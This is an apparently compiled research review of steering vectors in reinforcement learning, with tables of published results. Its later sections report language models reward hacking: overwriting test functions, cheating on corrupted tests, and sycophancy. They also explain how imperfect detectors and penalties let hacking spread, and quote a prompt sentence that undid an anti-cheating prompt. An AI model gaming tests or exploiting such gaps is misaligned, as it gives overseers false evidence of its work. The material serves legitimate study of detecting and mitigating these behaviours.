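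In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) use such a measurement with language models that act as agents in simulated homes, shops and laboratories. They try a fixed list of intensities and keep the largest one whose next-token KL divergence stays under a limit. If the candidates were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5 and the limit were 0.1, this search would choose 0.75 for the 1% behaviour above, which gives a divergence of 0.06 and raises the behaviour to about 9%. An intensity of 1 would give a divergence of 0.14, which exceeds the limit.

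The table shows average scores out of 100 on four agent benchmarks. The fixed vectors come from averaging over a whole dataset, whereas Neural Procedural Memory builds a vector for each task from similar past attempts.

| Model | No steering | Fixed contrastive vector | Neural Procedural Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 18.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 16.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 22.8 | 36.3 |

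Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-8B, fixed vectors raised success on household tasks from 39.6% to 47.0% but cut the shopping score from 46.3 to 20.7. Neural Procedural Memory did better on both, at 56.7% and 48.2. The comparison doesn't show how much the KL limit contributed, because the method changes the vectors as well as their intensity. Testing the candidate intensities added about 130 milliseconds, which may matter when training uses many thousands of rollouts.

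A KL limit controls the size of the change but not its usefulness. In a football simulation, Poupart and colleagues matched several interventions to about the same KL divergence. With divergences close to 0.1, a random direction left the team at about six completed passes per match, while the vector from Policy Gradient Steering raised the number to about 30.

Small per-token divergences also add up, so a limit that seems strict for one token can still allow a large mismatch over a long response.

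VSPO keeps its intensities fixed, so the KL divergence they produce changes as the model learns. In the toy model, an intensity of 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.005 when the behaviour has a probability of 1%, but 0.098 when it reaches 50%. Limiting the divergence to 0.1 would allow an intensity of about 0.9 at 1% and 0.3 at 50%. Training might therefore benefit from steering a rare behaviour more strongly at first and less strongly as it becomes common, provided that the early rollouts remain readable and accurate.

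### One vector, four behaviours

All these methods use higher intensity to produce more of one behaviour, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that higher intensity need not have this effect. Under the hypothesis, high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. In a common version, a longer vector in the same direction also means more of the concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different intensities. Each intensity affects only the intended task.

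In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each produce their own behaviour but together produce an unrelated third one. So combining a brevity vector with an expertise vector may not give brief, expert answers, even if each vector works on its own.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so a contrastive vector such as VSPO's might work more smoothly. Hewitt sees no good reason to regard contrastive vectors as more natural, but accepts that some directions may act linearly. The experiments show that control through steering intensity can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary vectors, so each vector needs its own test.

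Other research gives reasons to test more than the average effect of steering. The same vector for the same concept can work on one sample and fail on the next. To explain this, Gao (2026) proposes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that some regions around a concept's main axis are sensitive to steering and others are not. If so, raising the intensity might strengthen the effect on responsive samples while doing little for the rest.

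*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) raises the concern that steering vectors may be less reliable for behaviours a model does not normally produce, which is where VSPO most depends on them.

A steering vector that works may not represent the concept it appears to control. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate components. Across four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among a vector's 20 strongest components at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This doesn't prove that the vectors lack the concepts, since the autoencoder's features may describe the concepts poorly, but it makes it harder to treat steering intensity as a direct measure of expertise or confidence.

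### Rewarding intensity as a stand-in for behaviour

VSPO's behaviour reward is proportional to intensity, so VSPO works best when the behaviour increases steadily across the training intensities. Suppose intensities of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 give average expertise scores of 20, 24, 26, 45 and 35. If the task rewards are tied, the rollout at 0.3 gets twice the advantage of the one at 0.15, although it is less expert. The update still favours expertise overall.

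The problem is worse if the strongest steering produces a different behaviour, as it can with Hewitt's vector. The most strongly steered rollout would then get the largest advantage in the group, and the model would learn the unrelated behaviour. The task reward would prevent this only if that behaviour also made the answer wrong.

Low intensities reduce this risk at the start of training, since a curve is more likely to be smooth over a short range. But training may move the model out of that range. If training builds the vector's effect into the weights, steering the model at 0.3 later in training may resemble steering the original model at a much higher intensity. Zhang and colleagues tested saved versions of the model and found that steered scores for the expert style kept rising throughout training, which is reassuring for that style, but other behaviours would need their own tests.

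A better reward might replace the intensity with the average behaviour score measured at that intensity. VSPO's theoretical analysis already uses a reward of this kind. With this reward, the rollout at 0.15 in the example above would get the largest advantage. Measuring these averages from 50 responses at each of five intensities, four times during training, would take 1,000 calls to the judge, compared with 51,200 for scoring every rollout in a 100-step run.

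## Training the vector itself by policy gradient

VSPO and ASE use vectors to shape the rollouts and then train the model's weights. Another approach freezes the weights and trains the vectors, so the reward determines their direction and length. This requires no contrasting examples or search over steering intensities, but the model shows the learned behavior only while the vectors are applied.

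### The gradient with respect to a vector

Suppose a vector v enters the residual stream at one layer, at every token position. The probability of a response now depends on v, so call it πᵥ(y | x). The REINFORCE derivation works for any numbers that the probabilities depend on. With v in place of the weights, it gives

∇ᵥJ = average over y from πᵥ of A(y) · ∇ᵥ log πᵥ(y | x).

A small change in v shifts the activation at every position by the same amount. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is therefore the sum of the gradients for the separate activations:

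∇ᵥ log πᵥ(y | x) = Σₛ ∂ log πᵥ(y | x) / ∂hₛ,

where hₛ is the activation at position s. Ordinary training computes these activation gradients anyway on the way to the weight gradients, so the method needs no new software machinery.

In the two-dimensional toy model, the activation is (1, 1), and its two numbers are the scores for ending the answer and for continuing. The vector v starts at (0, 0). The gradient of the log-probability is (0.5, −0.5) for ending and (−0.5, 0.5) for continuing. With a reward of 1 for ending, 0 for continuing and a baseline of 0.5, either outcome gives an update of (0.25, −0.25). One step at a learning rate of 1 sets v to (0.25, −0.25) and raises the probability of ending from 50% to 62%.

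The contrastive vector in the same example was (2, −1), which is (1.5, −1.5) plus (0.5, 0.5). The second part raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the output. The gradient has no such part because it measures only what changes the probabilities.

The same steered model generates the rollouts and is trained on them, so the rollouts are on-policy and the mismatch that complicates VSPO and ASE doesn't arise.

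Training one steering vector per layer involves few parameters. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, so the vectors have 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 parameters in total. The whole model has about 7.6 billion, roughly 76,000 times as many.

### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors in seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The method is called "bias-only" because a constant vector acts like a bias. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise. The training objective was similar to GRPO's but didn't divide by the standard deviation after subtracting the group's average reward.

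The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and the AIME competitions. The last column compares the gain from vectors with the gain from training all the weights.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
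| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

In six of the seven models, the vectors did about as well as full training. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which also had one of the weakest starting points.

The strength of this result depends on how good the full training was. Other groups' fully trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 78% and 82% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for Sinii and colleagues' fully trained version and 74.7% for their vectors. On OlympiadBench, which is harder, the best outside result was 47.9%, compared with 37.2% for their full training and 36.6% for their vectors. The other groups used different training recipes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a longer or better-tuned full training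 run might have beaten the vectors by more. The paper's error ranges come from repeated evaluations, so they don't include variation between training runs.

Vectors did fall short of full training in a smaller set of experiments, in which Sinii and colleagues trained and tested four models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The gap was 5 to 7 points in three of the models, likely because a vector adds the same values at every token. They tested this explanation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices so that the addition depends on the activation at each token. LoRA cut the gap in those three models to between 1 and 2.5 points. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes the gap, but this slightly overstates their results. Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA on the MATH dataset remained 3 points behind full training.

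The limit on capacity sometimes helped. After training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 48.7% of the harder MATH problems with vectors and 40.8% with full training. Sinii and colleagues suggest that changing so few numbers acts as regularisation, which makes the model less likely to fit details of the training set.

### What vectors at different layers do

Steering vectors with a hundred thousand trained parameters are easier to study than a model's billions of weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by the same group first released in September 2025, trains a vector at one layer at a time and then investigates how it works. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same six benchmarks, with answers sampled at temperature 1 for every version.

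| What the researchers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| A vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| A vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| A vector at the best single layer | 40.1% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9% |
| All the weights | 43.8% |

After the last layer, the model only has to convert its output into token probabilities, so a vector added there can do little more than make some tokens more likely and others less likely. When the researchers compared the vector with each token's output direction, the closest match was "To". The probability of "To" rose mainly at the first position of the answer, where it might begin a phrase such as "To solve this".

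They then left out the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt beat the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps acting on later tokens, where it can do harm.

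A vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer before the output. That layer has an attention part, in which each position draws on earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. To see which part mattered, the researchers inserted the vector at different points within the layer:

- Inserting it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.
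- Inserting it after the whole layer gave results close to those of a last-layer vector.
- Changing only the calculations that decide which earlier tokens a position attends to had little effect in Qwen.

In Qwen, the vector therefore seems to work partly through the MLP and partly by acting directly on the output, while leaving the attention pattern almost unchanged. A vector trained from scratch at the point between attention and the MLP did equally well in both models. Besides "To", the second-to-last vector favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may make the model less likely to finish too early.

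Vectors in the middle layers produced the largest gains, and their mechanism is the least clear. When the shift caused by an early vector reaches a much later layer, it is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. At the output, however, vectors from every layer except the last produce similar shifts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Different changes inside the network may therefore produce much the same change in the text.

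Training a vector at the wrong layer can also give very poor results. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen, counting from 0, reached only about 21%. The cause was the step that rescales activations as they enter layer 25, since a vector inserted just after that step worked about as well as one at layer 25.

### What transfers between models

The researchers also moved complete sets of vectors between related models, for example from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions. They measured the gain relative to the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. Across 14 transfers, the median was about one third, with wide variation:

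| Vectors from | Used in | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −34% |

Vectors trained on base models worked fairly well in the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that instruction tuning preserves much of what the vectors act on. But the last row shows that a transferred vector can also make a model worse. Liu and Sreedhar report a similar problem in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. Their vector for cognitive biases, which came from a linear classifier on activations without reinforcement learning, controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a sibling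 model trained on another model's reasoning.

### Replacing correct answers with a majority vote

Vector training can work without an answer key. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, September 2026) trains one vector per layer with a reward based on agreement. The model writes 32 to 64 rollouts for each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1, the others get −1, and GRPO updates the vectors.

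Training 100,352 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.67%, the mean of three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.57 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 79.5%.

Vakada and colleagues trained the vectors on the same 500 problems used in the test, without their answers. This is normal for *test-time* training, in which a model adapts to the questions it must answer, but it doesn't show whether the vectors help with other problems. The team therefore applied the finished vectors to 4,500 other MATH problems. Most of the gain carried over, with accuracy rising from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the mathematical model.

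For Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting without training gave 73.4%. The trained model scored only about three points higher, but it needs one response per question, while voting needs dozens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting gave 65.5%, so the gain from training over voting was considerably larger.

Vakada and colleagues also ran the method with correct answers in place of the vote, and with all the weights in place of the vectors:

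| Model and what they trained | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vectors | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 77.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all weights | 83.8% | 85.1% |

Using correct answers did not improve the vectors' results, but it added 11 points when all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights were trained. The vectors may lack the capacity to use the extra information. Some of the 11 points could also be memorisation, since the model was trained with rewards based on the answers to the test questions. Scoring the fully fine-tuned models on the other 4,500 problems would help separate these two explanations.

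The number of trainable parameters mattered less than their location. A LoRA version with as many parameters, placed in part of the attention calculation, reached only 69.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test with vectors at nine layers, the squared length of the reward gradient at each layer closely predicted the ranking of final accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.92). Measuring it took one pass over 16 problems, so it might be a way to choose a layer with little compute.

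A vote helps only when the model's most common answer tends to be right. Vakada and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is more likely than every other answer, the probability of a wrong vote falls exponentially with the number of rollouts. In their sample of 64 problems, the vote's accuracy rose from 40.6% with one rollout to 79.7% with 64 rollouts. If a particular mistake is more likely than the correct answer, extra rollouts make the vote more likely to choose that mistake.

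Training then penalizes rare correct answers. Suppose five of eight rollouts make the same mistake, two make other mistakes and one is correct. The five each get an advantage of about 0.77 and the correct one gets −1.29, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer. In ordinary GRPO, a lone correct answer would get a large positive advantage.

The vote also rewards consistent answers whether or not they are correct. On a visual mathematics benchmark, the trained model answered "0" to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. On an audio benchmark, one template for counting speech sounds accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. On a set of diagram questions, part of the gain came from the scoring program being able to read more of the answers.

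### Does reinforcement learning mostly amplify existing abilities?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers mainly brings out reasoning that a base model can already do. Sinii and colleagues regard their results as evidence for this. The same vectors are used for every question, so they can't contain the solution to any particular question and must rely on calculations that the frozen layers already perform. The label-free results also fit this view, since a majority vote adds no knowledge from outside the model. Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right nearly three quarters of the time before any training.

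The vectors' small size is weaker evidence than it seems that they only strengthen features the network already has. Sinii and colleagues call this a "working assumption", and results interpreted under that assumption can't also prove it. A hundred thousand 16-bit numbers hold about 1.6 million bits, which in principle is far more than the answers to 500 problems require. A constant vector can also affect different inputs differently, because the layers after it are nonlinear. Hewitt's vector shows that a single direction can produce four unrelated behaviours at four intensities. The gains on unseen problems make memorisation unlikely here, but they don't rule out that the vectors taught the model a new general procedure.

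Another possibility is that much of the gain has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.9% to 57.5% on MATH-500, and a model that couldn't do the mathematics would be unlikely to learn it from about 28 constant vectors. The low initial score more likely came from the model failing to put its answers in the box that the scoring program reads, or failing to stop after giving them. Lyu found that such formatting problems explained most of the apparent gain in some other models.

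Reinforcement learning also makes models less random, which raises the average score of sampled answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7% with sampling at temperature 1 and 21.5% with greedy decoding. Full training raised the sampled score to 26.4%, so greedy decoding alone achieved two thirds of that improvement.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that full training and vector training taught the model the same things. Full training did better with Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K and with correct answers in Vakada and colleagues' comparison. In each case, it may have added something that constant vectors cannot. The models were all fairly small, and the language tasks were mostly mathematics. Much longer training of larger models could produce abilities that no vector would bring out.

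A more direct test would compare which problems the base and trained models can solve in many attempts, say 1,000 each. If the trained model solves only problems that the base model also solves, amplification is a good description. Single-attempt accuracy can't show this. For small models on standard mathematics problems, the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of amplification, better formatting and less randomness in sampling.

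### Policy Gradient Steering

Sinii and colleagues update their vectors over many steps, with new rollouts each time. Policy Gradient Steering, which Poupart and colleagues introduced in July 2026, needs only one gradient estimate. It takes a batch of scored trajectories from a frozen policy and computes

v = average over decisions of ρ · (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o).

Here o is what the policy observes, a is the action it takes, G is the total (possibly discounted) reward from that decision onward, and b is a baseline. The importance weight ρ equals 1 if the policy produced the trajectories itself. Each decision contributes the change in activation that would have made its action more likely, multiplied by how well things went afterwards. The result is essentially the first step of training a vector that starts at zero. A limit on KL divergence then sets its intensity.

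The method was developed because contrastive vectors failed in the gridworld navigation task, which has an upper and a lower route. The network has the same activation h at the fork whichever route it then takes, so the contrast there is h − h = 0.

The policy gradient separates the two actions because it depends on how each action's probability changes with h. Suppose h consists of the scores for going up and going down, and the network goes up 43% of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is (0.57, −0.57) for going up and (−0.43, 0.43) for going down. If the upper route gives a reward of 1 and the lower route gives −1, one journey by each route contributes (0.57, −0.57) and (0.43, −0.43) respectively. Their average is (0.5, −0.5), which favours going up even though h was the same on both journeys.

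The experiment gave the following results when each method learned from the frozen policy's own journeys:

| Method | Upper route, when that is the target | Lower route, when that is the target |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive vector | 41% | 52% |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

Policy Gradient Steering performed almost as well as fine-tuning while storing 32 numbers instead of 484, and it made the average journey only slightly longer. With one example of each route, it still reached 82% and 83%, while the contrastive vector stayed at 40% and 55%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Policy Gradient Steering acted on two layers and the contrastive vector on one, but the difference at the fork would also be zero in a second layer.

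Poupart and colleagues used Maia-1500, a chess network that imitates human players rated about 1500. They built one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. On new puzzles, a vector raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.403 on average, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. Fine-tuning raised it by 0.382. With all three vectors active, the gain was 0.804, almost the same as the 0.807 from combining three fine-tuned versions. The vectors took up 1,152 numbers, compared with 663,552 for the fine-tuned changes.

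Every tactic gained at least 1.5 times as much from the three vectors together as from its own vector alone. Poupart and colleagues conclude that the objectives are compatible. Alternatively, each vector may mostly encode something the puzzles have in common, such as a preference for forcing moves, so that adding three is like raising the intensity of one. The ranking of methods also changed with the network. In the version that imitates weaker players, Policy Gradient Steering had the smallest gain of the four methods compared. None of the four was a contrastive vector, so only the gridworld tests the argument about the fork.

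In simulated football, vectors meant to increase passing raised the average number of completed passes for three of four teams but lowered it from 70 to 28 for the fourth. The averages come from five matches each and vary a lot.

All of these experiments used game-playing policies, not language models. The argument about the fork still applies to language models when a correct and an incorrect answer follow the same prompt, because the activations just before the answer begins are identical and their difference is zero. A contrast taken later in the text can be useful, but it partly reflects words the model has already written. The reward gradient can still carry information about which opening words tend to lead to correct answers, and the last-layer vector in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* had its largest effect at the start of the answer. Contrasting two different prompts also avoids the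 zero difference, which may help explain why Ye and colleagues got good vectors from instructions.

### Compared with steering the samples

A trained vector is as easy to remove as any other steering vector, and a developer can store many of them for one model. VSPO and ASE produce a model that needs no vector, which is simpler to run but harder to reverse. Easy removal is a disadvantage if the behaviour is meant to be permanent, because anyone with access to the model's files can delete the vector.

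Training vectors also takes less memory and compute than full training, though compute falls by less than the number of parameters does. For Qwen2.5-14B, Sinii and colleagues report that the optimiser's memory fell from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes, and the time spent sending updated parameters to the generation software over 314 steps fell from 52 minutes to 34 seconds. But training still requires generating every rollout and computing gradients through the model's frozen layers. Vakada and colleagues measured 4.5 to 5 GPU-hours per run for vectors and about 80 for full training, a 16- to 18-fold reduction with 76,000 times fewer parameters. VSPO and ASE train all the weights in their main form, so they don't get this reduction.

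Training the weights offers more capacity than training a constant vector, because the vector adds the same thing at every token. The GSM8K results suggest that this limitation sometimes matters, though it may not for a single trait such as brevity.

Training a vector doesn't solve the sparse-reward problem. Sinii and colleagues start their vectors at zero, so the first rollouts come from the original model, and groups miss a rare behaviour as often as in ordinary GRPO. Training can still succeed from a very low starting accuracy if the groups are large enough. With 64 rollouts per problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from solving 0.63% of GSM8K problems to solving 73.8%. If every problem had the same chance of success, about a third of groups of 64 would initially contain a correct answer, compared with 5% of groups of eight.

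Starting from a contrastive vector instead of zero might help, since in the toy model an initial intensity of 1 makes the average gradient for a 1% behaviour about 14 times as large. Policy-gradient training could then correct the vector's direction. There would be no mismatch between sampling and learning, because both would include the vector. The original weights would not change, so a developer who wanted the behaviour without the vector would still need a method like VSPO.

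## Steering against unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model traits that its developers did not intend. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, the model may become *sycophantic*, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. It may also learn *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in the grader to earn the reward without doing the task. A steering vector for the unwanted trait could help. Developers could subtract it from the finished model's activations, add it during training so that the weights change less towards the trait, or use it to measure the trait as training proceeds.

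### Why reward makes a trait more common

A trait spreads when the rollouts that show it earn more reward than the others, even if the trait did not cause the higher reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Previous discussion of these pressures has been mostly qualitative.

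The basic arithmetic for GRPO is simple. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's log-weight in the policy grows with each batch by

learning constant × f × Ā,

where f is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage. Suppose four of eight rollouts flatter the user, and three of those four earn the reward, compared with one of the other four. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the flattering rollouts average 0.5 and f × Ā is 0.25. If two rollouts of each kind had earned the reward, it would be zero. Advantages average zero across a group, so f × Ā is the covariance between the trait and the advantage. That is why a correlation with reward is enough.

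Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, saw a correlated trait spread in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tests its code. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and it hacked in 79% afterwards. In another test, a perfect detector removed every hacking rollout from the updates, but hacking still rose to 0.9%. This was probably because rollouts that solved the problem and also replaced the test function stayed in the batch, and reinforcing them reinforced part of the hack.

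A penalty can fail for a similar reason. In one run, the detector missed 10% of hacks. A missed hack received a reward of 3.5, and a detected hack received 0.5, the same as an honest failure in the right format. The average reward for a hack was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than for an honest failure, and hacking spread.

### Steering away from the trait after training

The simplest use of the vector is to subtract it whenever the finished model runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, with no further training, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. The model worked as a coding agent on ImpossibleBench, where deliberately corrupted tests make cheating the only way to pass. The desired response is an honest solution that fails.

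They started from 24 of the model's earlier attempts, in which another language model had marked the sentences that planned a hack and those that declined one. They then built vectors at layer 35 in three ways:

- For the contrastive vector, they compared each kind of sentence with the rest of the same attempt, then subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction.
- For the optimised vector, they used gradient descent to make the hacking sentences less likely and six sentences refusing to cheat more likely.
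- For the rules vector, they gave the model a list of rules against reward hacking and contrasted the passages that cited the rules with the rest of its reasoning.

They also tried *capping*, which changes an activation only when its component along a direction exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, a component of 5 becomes 2 and a component of 1 stays as it is. The table shows some of the settings they tested.

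| Intervention | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Contrastive vector, subtracted | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Contrastive vector, capped | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, capped | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Rules vector, added | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

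The fall in cheating is too large to be chance. The effect on ability is less certain, because each figure comes from only 60 attempts. The 90% confidence interval for the unsteered model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so both the rise to 82% and the fall to 65% could be chance.

Putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They show that adding one sentence, which told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, undid most of the prompt's benefit. They don't report testing the steered model with the same sentence, so it is unclear whether steering would have been more robust.

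The vectors also reduced reward hacking outside programming. On 309 written tasks that invite it, the contrastive vector lowered the rate from 42% to 28%. An optimised vector with refusal sentences suited to these tasks lowered it to 12%. A higher intensity lowered it to 6% but raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 11%.

These experiments involve no reinforcement learning. A vector built early in training may remain valid later, which matters if developers want to use the method on a model that is still training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), steering with a monitor prepared on the base model cut detected hacking in the updated model to zero on 64 coding problems. The model kept all twelve of its successful solutions and gained two more. However, the trait is still in the weights, so it returns whenever someone runs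 the model without the intervention.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

The July 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits) also proposed *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit training text that shows it.

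In the toy model, suppose every training example shows the trait and the model starts with a probability p of 50% of showing it. The gradient on the trainable weight is 1 − p, or 0.5, and one step at a learning rate of 1 raises p to 62%. Adding the vector at an intensity of 1 raises p to 95% before training, so the gradient is only 0.05. After one step at the same learning rate, p is 51% once the vector is removed.

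*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* compares preventative steering with subtracting a vector after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more likely to make things up. Both kinds of steering returned this tendency to its original level. Subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and damaged general knowledge, while preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and general knowledge intact.

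### Would it work in reinforcement learning?

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to add an unwanted trait's vector during reinforcement learning and then remove it, though the literature is moving fast and one could easily exist. Zhang and colleagues compared VSPO with a fine-tuning method based on persona vectors, which leaves the question open. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties and special prompts, but not steering, in two environments, one of which rewards sycophancy.

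The results from fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the vector can change which text the model trains on. In the toy model, if the reward favours the trait and the vector is present during both sampling and the update, the average gradient is p(1 − p). For a trait that starts at 50%, an intensity of 1 reduces the gradient from 0.25 to about 0.045, as intended. But for a trait that starts at 1%, the same intensity makes the gradient about 14 times as large, because the steered model produces more examples of the trait for the reward to reinforce. The gradient falls below its original value only at intensities above about 3, where nearly every rollout shows the trait.

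Sampling without the vector and adding it only for the update avoids this problem, but in the toy model the vector then has no effect on the total update. It shifts the gradient of every response's log-probability by the same amount, and the advantages average to zero, so the shifts cancel. In supervised fine-tuning, every example has the same positive weight, so the shifts add up. Real models are nonlinear, so the shifts would cancel only approximately, but I still don't expect preventative steering to work under GRPO without changes.

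<br>

With reward hacking, a vector that made every rollout hack successfully would make all the rewards equal, so the model would not learn programming either. Sycophancy might be a better candidate, since a flattering answer can still be right or wrong.

The closest experiment with a vector is probably *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, which uses the loophole from Ariahw and colleagues. It trains two small sets of added weights side by side. The first set, which is reset after training, starts out pointing along a "hack minus clean" direction in the hope that it will absorb whatever the model learns about hacking. The model hacked 52.9% of the time with both sets in place and 19.5% after the first was reset. But a control with the direction reversed ended at 22%, so the direction itself may explain little of the improvement.

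Such tests can be misleading. In an earlier version of that experiment, sorting the training samples with a hacking vector cut hacking from 32.3% to zero, but so did sorting them with a vector for vampires versus werewolves. The hacking examples had come from outside the model and the honest ones from the model itself, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them.

A prompt can play a similar role to the vector. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training saying that hacking is acceptable, then removes it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack under such prompts scored about as well on tests of broader misalignment as models that never learned to hack. The method is less reliable at preventing the hacking itself. Ariahw and colleagues found that in some runs the model hacked little once the prompt was removed, while in others it had learned the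 hack almost completely.

### Measuring the trait during training

A vector can also be used to measure a trait, because the *projection* of an activation onto the trait's direction is a single number that should rise as the model shows more of the trait. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They then tracked the projection onto it while GRPO trained two small models on programming problems with a similar loophole. The projection rose along with hacking and separated hacking rollouts from others far better than projections onto directions for verbosity, formality or code style did. Directions extracted before and after training were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

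Wu and Tang also used the direction to intervene during training. One method removes it from the activations while the model writes its rollouts. Another only lowers the reward of rollouts with above-average shortcut scores. For comparison, they penalised rollouts that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged to be hacks.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
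|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed from rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from Claude | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

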